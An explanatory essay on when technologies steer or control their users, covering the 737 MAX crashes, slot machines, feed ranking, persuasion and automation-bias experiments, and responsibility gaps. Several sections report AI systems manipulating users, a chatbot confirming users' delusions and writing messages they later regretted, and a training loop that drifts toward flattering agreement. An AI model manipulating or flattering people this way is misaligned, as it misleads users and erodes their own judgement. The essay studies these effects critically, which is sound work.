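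In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, hilariusbookbinder proposes that a tool must increase its user's agency, as a rake does for someone clearing leaves. Morphine can be a tool after an operation, because a patient who isn't in agony can do more for herself. If she becomes addicted, she can do less, and the essay concludes that "the servant becomes the master". hilariusbookbinder worries that people who let AI do all their thinking will become its tools.

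Samuel Butler had used almost the same image in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed most of its machines out of fear of them. A writer in that country asks how many people already spend their lives in bondage to machines, tending them day and night. He argues that machines can reproduce even though they need people to build them, just as red clover reproduces even though it needs bees. The modern essay makes a similar argument about birds' nests. A good nest shelters birds that later build more nests like it, so one could say that nests use birds to make nests. In the same way, AI uses people, who supply its training data and decide which systems survive.

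These comparisons show that something can benefit from people's behaviour without intending to, but not that it controls them. If birds found a better place to lay eggs, no nest would do anything to bring them back, and there would be fewer nests. Withdrawal does pull the addict back whenever she tries to stop. But the morphine has no target for her behaviour, although someone who sells it to her may have one.

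### Four questions to ask

Where being steered turns into being controlled is partly a matter of degree, but four questions help to locate it.

1. **Who sets the target?** Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, choosing what to aim at is as much a part of control as getting it. The philosopher and priest Ivan Illich had a similar test in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). A good tool, he thought, is one that people can use as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they have chosen themselves. His example was the telephone, because anyone with a coin could ring whoever they liked and say what they wanted.

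2. **Who can notice an error and correct it?** A person can be part of a process and still have no say in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow the example of a weapons operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. He has too little information, and too few options, to be in control of the weapon.

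3. **Who can stop, at a cost they can bear?** An off switch gives control only to someone who knows about it. As the Ministry of Defence card points out, a user who doesn't know that a device has a switch isn't in control of it, although a better-informed user of the same device could be. Knowing about the switch isn't enough either, if using it would cost her the rent.

4. **Whose change of aim would change the outcome?** List uses a test like this to find what controls an action, and one can apply it to several parties at once. If Nora's boss decided that the northern streets should come first, her route would change. If Nora decided the same thing, it wouldn't. tsvibt (2022) calls this kind of arrangement transmission: X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The boss controls the driver by controlling how the map controls her.

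None of these questions is enough by itself. The dialysis patient can't stop, for example, but nobody is setting targets for her.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a machine can overpower its users without having any intentions. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a program that could tilt part of the tail to bring the nose down. It did this when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

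On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) reconstructs what happened after the crew retracted the flaps:

1. The false reading met the condition for MCAS to start.
2. MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees a second, for up to about nine seconds.
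3. The captain pressed a switch on his control column, which stopped MCAS and brought the nose back up.
4. Five seconds after he released the switch, the reading was still too high, so MCAS started again.

This happened more than twenty times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the switch too briefly to counteract MCAS. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

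MCAS had the parts of a feedback loop, but the measurement was wrong, and the reading stayed too high to stop the program even as the nose went down. The captain's repeated corrections only paused the program, which did not treat them as a sign of a fault. In earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose further down. Boeing disabled this for MCAS because a pilot might be pulling the column back in the situation MCAS was designed for.

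Boeing had set the target. The pilots noticed the error and kept correcting it, but they didn't know its source, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. They could have stopped MCAS with a pair of switches that cut the power to the tail's motor. The evening before, another crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had done this in the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely. That crew didn't record everything that had happened, so the next crew took off without knowing how the first had solved the problem.

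On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches. But the aircraft was flying very fast, and the Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew couldn't move the tail by hand. The motor's power then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds after the pilots last used the electric switch. All 157 people on board died. The American safety board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the investigators had said too little about how the crew handled the emergency.

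The pilots were already doing all they could to climb, so changing their aims would have made no difference. A different decision at Boeing would have changed what happened, and the company later altered MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once per event. But nobody at Boeing wanted the aircraft to dive, so in Dennett's sense nobody was controlling it in its last minutes. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without anything else gaining it, and this is a clear example.

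MCAS didn't control the pilots either, because it had no target for their behaviour and took no measurements of them. It overrode them by taking away their control of the plane. A machine can override its users without having intentions, as long as it is more persistent or stronger than they are.

### A seat at a slot machine

A slot machine acts on its user. For *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years talking to gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. A gambler she calls Mollie told her that she played to keep playing, not to win. Playing put her in a state that gamblers call "the zone", where nothing else seemed to matter.

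Like the player herself, the industry wants her to keep playing, and it measures this as "time on device". Slot machine designers make the game fast, give frequent small payouts, and weight the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just above or below the winning line. Schüll argues that addiction arises from the interaction between the player and the machine, so neither the player's weakness nor the machine's design explains it alone.

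An ordinary slot machine has no feedback loop that includes Mollie's state of mind. The odds are the same whether she is absorbed or about to leave. It steers her the way a thrower affects a ball, because its designers worked out in advance what tends to keep people in their seats. But a casino can add a feedback loop that includes the player. Schüll describes a company that tracked its customers' play and estimated how much each could lose before she went home unhappy. When a customer approached that amount, an employee brought her a small reward, such as a meal voucher. This system has all the parts of a thermostat's feedback loop, but it regulates the customer instead of a room's temperature.

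Mollie would go home after an hour if the casino decided to send people home then, but if she made that decision herself, she might still be there at dawn. So when the tracking works, the casino is the controller, and the machine and the employee with the voucher are its means. The control is narrow, because the casino can influence how long Mollie plays but can't make her take up another hobby. Under Dennett's definition, a controller must have power over a thing's whole range of normal states, and hardly anyone has that over another adult, so it makes more sense to say that the casino controls one thing about her, which is how long she plays.

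Whether a gambling machine controls its user also depends on the player. Someone who loses twenty dollars and goes to dinner has little difficulty stopping, so the machine doesn't control him, even if it controls others in the same casino.

### A feed that holds attention

A social media feed has a loop from the start. A ranking program predicts how likely a user is to click on each post, watch it to the end or share it, and multiplies each prediction by a weight. In simplified form:

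score = (weight for clicks × chance of a click) + (weight for watching × chance of watching to the end) + ...

The program puts the highest-scoring posts at the top, records what the user does and uses that record to improve its predictions. The company sets the weights, so it decides what the program optimizes for.

A defender of the company can reply that the user sets it too, since the predictions come from her own clicks. That is partly true. If Nora gets bored of cookery and starts watching videos about boats, she will soon see more of them. But suppose she meant to look for ten minutes and stayed for an hour. Something went wrong by her standard, but the program counts the extra time as a success and will do more of the same. She can influence which videos hold her attention much more easily than she can change the program's aim of holding it.

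Most people can easily close the app, so the company is steering them through the program rather than controlling them. It is closer to control for someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to stop, or who would lose touch with her friends or customers if she left. Even then, no one at the company may have chosen how the program keeps her there. The company set viewing time as the target, and training led the program to show Nora arguments about parking because they kept her watching.

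### Work directed by software

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in a factory "the machine makes use of him". The machine sets the pace, and the worker has to follow its movements. Marx thought that the owner could build his demands into the machine, but that the machine itself wanted nothing.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes a similar point about AI. Automation theorists call a person assisted by a machine a centaur, with a human head on a strong body. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow's example is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has AI cameras that track where he looks and can count it against him if he sings. He is there because the van can't carry a parcel to the door. Margaryan notes that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 for a partnership between people and computers, admitted that people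 might stay "in the loop" more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

Software that directs work meets all four tests more clearly than a feed does. The employer sets the target. The software measures the worker against it and reports any departure, so an error is whatever the employer counts as one, even if the worker stopped because of a loose dog. She can leave only by giving up her wages. Her work changes when the employer's aims change, but she may get a warning if her own do.

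A 2024 report by the staff of a US Senate committee illustrates the last point. According to the report, an internal team at Amazon found a link between the speed of warehouse work and injuries, and recommended changes that the company didn't adopt. Amazon called the report misleading, said the team's analysis was mistaken, and denied that it sets fixed quotas. The two sides disagree about the danger and about how demanding the targets are, but both treat the pace of work as something Amazon's managers could change, rather than as something beyond human control.

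Some of this control doesn't feel like being given orders. Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing drivers for seven years, described in a 2024 article how their apps constantly offer small choices, such as whether to accept the next ride. The drivers develop tactics and see themselves as skilful, which helps keep them working under terms they had no part in setting. They are, in Wheeler's phrase, self-controlling agents, but the company sets the prices and penalties they respond to.

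Marx's account also gives a reason to doubt that the owner is the controller. He thought that competition forces owners too, since one who slows down may lose business to one who doesn't. If every warehouse company would raise the pace whatever its managers wanted, the pace might be nobody's choice. But a large company usually has some choice about how hard its employees work, and even an owner with little choice about the pace has more than the person scanning the parcels.

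### Can something manipulate without meaning to?

If a program finds ways to influence people that no one at the company chose, it isn't obvious whether anyone is manipulating those people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four possible criteria for manipulation: an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm.

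A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward it gets in training. A ranking program can have an incentive to change Nora's tastes if what it shows her today affects her tastes, and her tastes affect what she watches tomorrow. How far ahead the program looks matters a great deal. Suppose that it can show her either gardening videos, which she watches for ten minutes every day, or quarrels. She watches quarrels for only six minutes on the first day, but each day she gets used to them and watches for three minutes more:

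| | First day | Whole week |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 10 minutes | 7 × 10 = 70 minutes |
| Quarrels | 6 minutes | 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 + 18 + 21 + 24 = 105 minutes |

Suppose a viewer prefers videos about gardening, but would watch more over a week if she developed a taste for videos of quarrels. A program that maximises her viewing on the first day will show her gardening, while one that maximises it over the week will show her quarrels. The second program will give her a taste for quarrels even if nobody told it to change her tastes.

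An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider intent, and say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. One sign of such intent would be that the system changes its methods to keep its influence when the old ones stop working. Kenton and colleagues look for the same kind of adjustment in their test of agency.

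Some philosophers think a manipulator must intend to influence someone covertly. Carroll and colleagues report a weaker view from Baron, that a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. On Baron's view, a company that has its program increase viewing time, without looking into how the program does so, could be manipulating people even if it doesn't intend to.

If manipulation didn't require intent at all, a system that acts at random could count as manipulative. As Carroll and colleagues observe, such a system could, by an extraordinary fluke, do exactly what a master manipulator would do. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation. Training, however, keeps whatever influences happen to work, including exploiting Nora's habits if that works. So it seems reasonable to say that manipulation needs a process that selects ways of influencing people because they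 work, but doesn't need anyone, or anything, that means to manipulate. Some people reserve the word for deliberate wrongdoing, but Nora would have the same reason to object whatever they called it.

Covertness is also hard to pin down. Persuasion usually happens in the open, so the other person can resist it. Nora may know that the company behind her feed wants her attention but not that it is training her to enjoy quarrels. Asking her whether she has noticed wouldn't settle the matter, because she might be wrong, and even the designers may not know what their program has learned. Harm is also hard to measure, because people's tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how someone would have changed without the system. This is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it directly. Covert influence also isn't always harmful. Making organ donation the default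 on a form greatly increases the number of donors, largely because people don't bother to change it.

### Dependence that people choose

Some people reply that most of this is only dependence, and that freely chosen dependence isn't control. Nora stopped memorising phone numbers because she had better things to remember. If she knows what she is giving up and would choose it again, it seems patronising to tell her that her phone controls her.

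In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents without checking, and put the information there because he once accepted it.

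If "The Extended Mind" is right that Otto's notebook is part of him, it makes little sense to say that the notebook controls him, just as nobody says that Inga is controlled by her memory. Butler had already considered this reply in *Erewhon*, where another writer argues against destroying the machines because they are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a spade in effect lengthens the forearm of the man using it.

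This is a good argument against treating all dependence as servitude, but it has two limits. The first is that people's separate choices can remove a choice they all had. Illich called this a radical monopoly. People buy cars freely, and then planners build shops and offices that nobody can reach on foot. Someone who would rather walk now has to drive. She may not be under anybody's control, but she no longer depends on a car by choice.

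The other limit comes from Clark and Chalmers's own example. Otto can trust his notebook because he is the only one who writes in it. Suppose he replaces the notebook with an app, and the company that runs the app can see what he looks up and change what he reads. He asks for the museum, and the app sends him to a gallery that has paid for visitors. He trusts the app as readily as he trusted the notebook, so if the notebook was part of his mind, the company can now edit part of his mind. The more a user relies on a tool as part of her own thinking, the less likely she is to notice when someone else uses it to steer her.

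In his 2019 lecture, Dennett agreed with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. But he added that loving your strings includes protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet, and that this requires keeping your thinking private. Privacy has a practical benefit here because a feedback controller can't correct what it can't measure. The company could still send every user to the same gallery, but it couldn't find out what works on Otto in particular, or notice that he had stopped going and try something else.

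## How much do today's systems steer the people who use them?

To measure how much a tool steers people, an experimenter can randomly split them into two groups and give the tool to only one, since nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. The groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference. Researchers have run such experiments on chatbots that argue, chatbots that give advice, and social media feeds. The main evidence on people who hand their own decisions to a chatbot is a study of real conversations, which has no comparison group.

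### Arguing with a machine

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 paid online volunteers. In the first three, each volunteer rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers a human or AI partner and didn't tell them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

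The researchers gave the human persuaders a lot of help. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

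| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 points |

No individual in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI was on average. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait about as long as a debater would, it did no better than the coached debaters.

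Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness, and predicted them better than the number of accurate claims did. The volunteers were also bad at spotting false claims, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

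The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting volunteers give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. All the chats were text conversations between strangers, with paid participants, so a friend or a doctor might do better against the AI than a debater did.

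False claims went with changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones did, which is evidence that the conversations steered people. Changing someone's mind with good information isn't obviously steering, because she presumably wants her opinions to be right, but these conversations didn't reliably serve that aim. The researchers set the direction by instructing the AI what to argue for and telling it to use plenty of facts. A campaign could do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides in a dispute have the best AI, the companies that build it could tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for.

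This influence falls well short of control. The volunteers could leave after two exchanges, and the AI wasn't there to change their opinions again when they drifted back over the following months. The experiments also don't show that a chatbot pushes people towards any opinion without being told to.

### Copying a wrong answer

If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes, but many people first think of 100. According to Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term*, the psychologists Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people puzzles of this kind and a chatbot that sometimes answered them wrongly.

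*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition from slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add a third system, artificial thinking that happens outside the brain. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with hardly any scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the university where both work, says they argue that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two.

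That is a lot to conclude from puzzles. They are useful because a wrong answer is easy to recognise with some thought, so someone who copies one probably hasn't thought much. But copying without checking can be sensible. Nora doesn't check her calculator's long division, and doing so would waste her time. Anyone who relies on a source that is usually right will sometimes repeat its errors. Nora's mistake, if she makes one, is trusting a chatbot as much as she trusts her calculator.

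Doctors have more reason to check what an AI tells them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. "Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did. Half the doctors were meant to get sound suggestions, and the other half were meant to get suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors.

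The doctors given flawed AI suggestions reasoned significantly worse than those given good ones. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports average scores of 73.3% and 84.9%, and says the errors affected three of the six cases. It attributes the difference to exposure to AI, but both groups had AI advice. Some of the difference may have come from good advice raising the second group's scores. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much harm the errors did. The doctors also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

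These experiments are evidence that some people don't check chatbots' answers enough. Neither shows that people had lost the ability to do the work themselves, so they aren't evidence of dependence. An ordinary mistake isn't steering either. If a street is missing from Nora's map, she may get lost, but the omission doesn't lead her toward any particular place.

In the doctors' trial, the researchers chose the errors, but someone else could choose them for profit. A drug company that could alter a chatbot's recommendations could steer doctors who were already inclined to accept them, without needing to persuade those doctors. A course on AI might not protect the doctors from this.

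### A week of conversations with Claude

Sometimes people want a chatbot to decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so this was partly a company's study of its own product.

They call a person disempowered if her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This isn't the same as losing a skill. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars isn't disempowered on their definition. A conversation seldom reveals what a person values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate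 or severe:

| What is at risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude supports a questionable belief or leaves a misperception alone | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

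To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small version of Claude first removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger version rated the rest and summarized the common patterns. In a separate check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate and Claude rated severe would count as a match. The rates are therefore rough, especially for severe cases.

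Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

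The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes to have acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, a user had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may not go back and tell Claude. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have done something similar on a friend's advice or without any advice.

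In most of these cases, the user set the direction. Typically, a user with a false belief arrived with a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Claude seldom invented the belief. When people let Claude decide how they should act, they usually asked for a script and accepted what it wrote. In one group of conversations, users had decided to win somebody over, and Claude chose nearly all the means, including ready-made romantic messages and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

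Some of these users were also dependent in the ordinary sense. They asked whether to shower or eat first, and were distressed when they neared their message limit. A few called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The users gave Claude this role, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude was holding them to a target of its own or Anthropic's, even though their obedience looks like control. A person can obey a horoscope in the same way, and may find it very hard to stop even though the horoscope has no intention of keeping her.

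Anthropic's part in the study is a reason for caution. The company has an interest in finding few severe cases, and Claude may miss the same harms when grading replies that it misses when writing them. But outsiders can't normally search these conversations, and Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that others could test other chatbots. They also reported a trend unfavorable to the company. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, because its users had, or because different users were leaving ratings.

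### Changing the order of a feed

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran the first large experiments on social media feeds. They replaced some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one. These people spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Many readers concluded that the ranking of posts matters less than its critics think.

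Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching off a ranking program may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X to keep to one kind of feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them finished the study. They randomly assigned each person to the feed ranked by X's program or the chronological one, regardless of which the person had used before. So some people switched the program on, some switched it off, and the others kept the feed they already had.

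Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the program on had these effects, compared with staying put:

- They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut down their use of X.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

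They moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of political attitudes, roughly enough to make someone in the middle of the group more conservative than 55% of it. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. Switching the program off had no significant effect on any of the attitudes, which agrees with the Meta result.

The accounts people followed may explain why. X's program showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Another explanation is that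 people who choose a chronological feed react differently to a ranked one. The researchers got the same result after adjusting for age, education and similar differences, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank posts for 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democracy. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt less hostile to the other party, and those who saw more felt more hostile. According to The Decoder, the researchers likened the shift to three years of normal change in the United States.

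*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect from a larger test, which tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people. Their own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Short surveys placed inside the feed found no effect. The test was also limited to people willing to keep a browser extension running, and many who installed it soon removed it.

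These experiments are evidence that today's systems steer their users, usually by a small amount. X's users could return to the chronological feed whenever they liked, so the ranking program didn't control most of them, but returning didn't undo its effect. The researchers chose the direction of influence in the other experiments, but it is harder to say who chose it on X. The company built the program, but that doesn't mean anyone there decided to make people more conservative. An earlier study had found that the program already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The posts it promoted also had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the tilt may have come from ranking posts by how many people react to them.

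### How training can change people without a plan

A program that looks a week ahead can gain by changing its user's tastes. But training can also change people when nothing in the process looks ahead. With a chatbot that learns from its users' approval, it could happen like this:

1. The chatbot replies to doubtful claims in different ways. Sometimes it agrees with the user, and sometimes it questions her.
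2. Users give a thumbs-up slightly more often when it agrees.
3. Engineers train the next version to produce replies that earn more approval. They needn't know that agreement is what earns it.
4. The new version agrees more often. Users get used to this, so a questioning reply now seems ruder than it did before, and fewer of them approve of it.
5. The next set of ratings favours agreement more strongly, and the process repeats.

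Here is an illustration with invented numbers. At first the chatbot agrees half the time, so there is one agreeing reply for each questioning one. Users approve of 70% of the agreeing replies and 60% of the questioning ones. Suppose that each round of training changes the ratio like this:

new ratio = old ratio × (approval of agreeing replies ÷ approval of questioning replies)

After one round the ratio is 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17 agreeing replies for each questioning one. What happens later depends on whether the users change too:

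| | Share of replies that agree, if users' tastes stay the same | Share of replies that agree, if approval of questioning replies falls by 2 points each round |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After 5 rounds | 68% | 75% |
| After 10 rounds | 82% | 96% |

In the right-hand column, the users have also become less tolerant of being questioned, and by the tenth round they approve of only 42% of the replies that question them. This happened because the users had a mild preference for agreement, the company chose to train on approval, and repeated rounds strengthened that preference. Nobody wanted this result, and the chatbot needn't want anything either. The same thing could happen with a feed, with viewing time in place of approval.

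The evidence for the second step is fairly good. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. That doesn't prove that the risky replies caused the higher approval rate, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

The third step did less well in a test. Companies often train a second network, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers had Claude invent 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, kept the 360 that proved most likely to, and had Claude write 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that a preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of disempowering replies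 among those picked hardly changed as the sets grew, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

This preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which isn't the same as learning from raw approval. Companies also train chatbots on written principles, which can discourage flattery. The real drift may therefore be much slower than in the illustration, or there may be none.

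The best evidence for the fourth step comes from X rather than from chatbots. People who switched on the ranking program followed new accounts, which changed what they would see later. No experiment here has tracked a chatbot's users through several versions to see whether they come to dislike being questioned.

One remedy would be to ask users for ratings later. If Nora sends a message that Claude wrote, she may give it a thumbs-up that evening but regret sending it by the weekend, and training on the later rating would discourage such messages. Later ratings would help less with false beliefs. Users who regretted their actions gave lower ratings than average, but those who had come to believe something false gave higher ones, and most of them still believed it.

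## Does the user answer for what a tool does?

Suppose that Nora's toaster has a hidden wiring fault, catches fire and destroys her neighbour's kitchen. The toaster had no intentions and Nora was using it, but it would be unfair to blame her. People who call AI a tool often reason in a way that would blame her anyway:

1. A tool has no intentions, so it can't be responsible for what happens.
2. So the person who used it is responsible.

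The conclusion needs another premise, that the user intended the outcome, foresaw it, or could have prevented it with reasonable care. If Nora had smelled burning all week and kept making toast, that premise would be true and she would deserve some of the blame.

Even if a machine had intentions, its user could still be to blame for what it does. If Nora pays a man to frighten her neighbour, both of them act intentionally. We could therefore know whether a machine has intentions without knowing whether its user is to blame.

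### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the maker and operator of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour, even in principle, and so can't be held responsible or liable for it. He thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so society would face harms for which nobody could be held responsible under its usual ideas of responsibility.

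In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa sets out Matthias's account of how programmers lose control of a machine. They no longer know the exact code that drives it, so they can't check the code for errors. The machine's surroundings come to shape its behaviour more than its starting state does. Programming, training and use blur together, and nobody can control each operation. One of Matthias's examples is a toy robot that learns to run around a flat, collides with a child and injures her.

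The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains the principle behind this, that people are less responsible for what they control less. The principle is reasonable, but a person can control a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict whether it will bite anyone, but he is still negligent, because he could foresee that it might and could have used a lead. Similarly, the toy's makers may not know that it will learn to run, but they know that small children will be near it, and they could limit its speed.

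People who profit from a risk may have to pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. In many places, a company that blasts rock must pay for its neighbours' broken windows however much care it took. It is liable because it chose the risk and makes money from it, whether or not its tools have intentions.

Matthias could rightly answer that paying for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. If the toy's makers tested it thoroughly and the injury was a fluke, making them pay doesn't make them guilty. But in that case perhaps nobody did anything wrong, as in many accidents that involve no learning machine. His argument is stronger against blame than against liability, because the law can hold someone liable without blaming them.

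### Tracing the machine's goals

Popa thinks the gap appears only if we ignore human goals. She accepts that AI systems have minimal agency and can set their own sub-goals, but holds that their main goals belong to the people who design and approve them. To find out who is responsible, she compares what a system did with the goal people gave it and with other norms it shouldn't undermine. The toy may have met its goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm.

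Popa's main example is an app that monitors people's mental health. Suppose it wrongly infers that a user has recovered, so it stops recommending help and the user falls ill again. Nobody programmed that inference, but the designers wanted the app to monitor health and it failed to. Popa would trace responsibility to them, and possibly to the doctors who judged the app suitable for that patient. An advantage of this method is that people can see that the app failed without understanding its inner workings.

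The method would still work if the app had goals of its own rather than borrowed ones. A riding school can be responsible for a horse that throws a beginner, even though the horse has its own goals. A bigger difficulty is that a machine can fail to meet its designers' goal without anyone being at fault. Popa says that if a Mars rover falls into a hole, its designers should plan for holes in future. That helps the next rover, but after the toy injures a child, someone has to decide what the makers owe that child, which may depend on what they could have foreseen. Popa agrees that people don't deserve blame for what they couldn't fully control. Her method therefore identifies whose choices we should examine, but we still have to ask what each person could have known and done.

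### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people may blame the person closest to it and look no further. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

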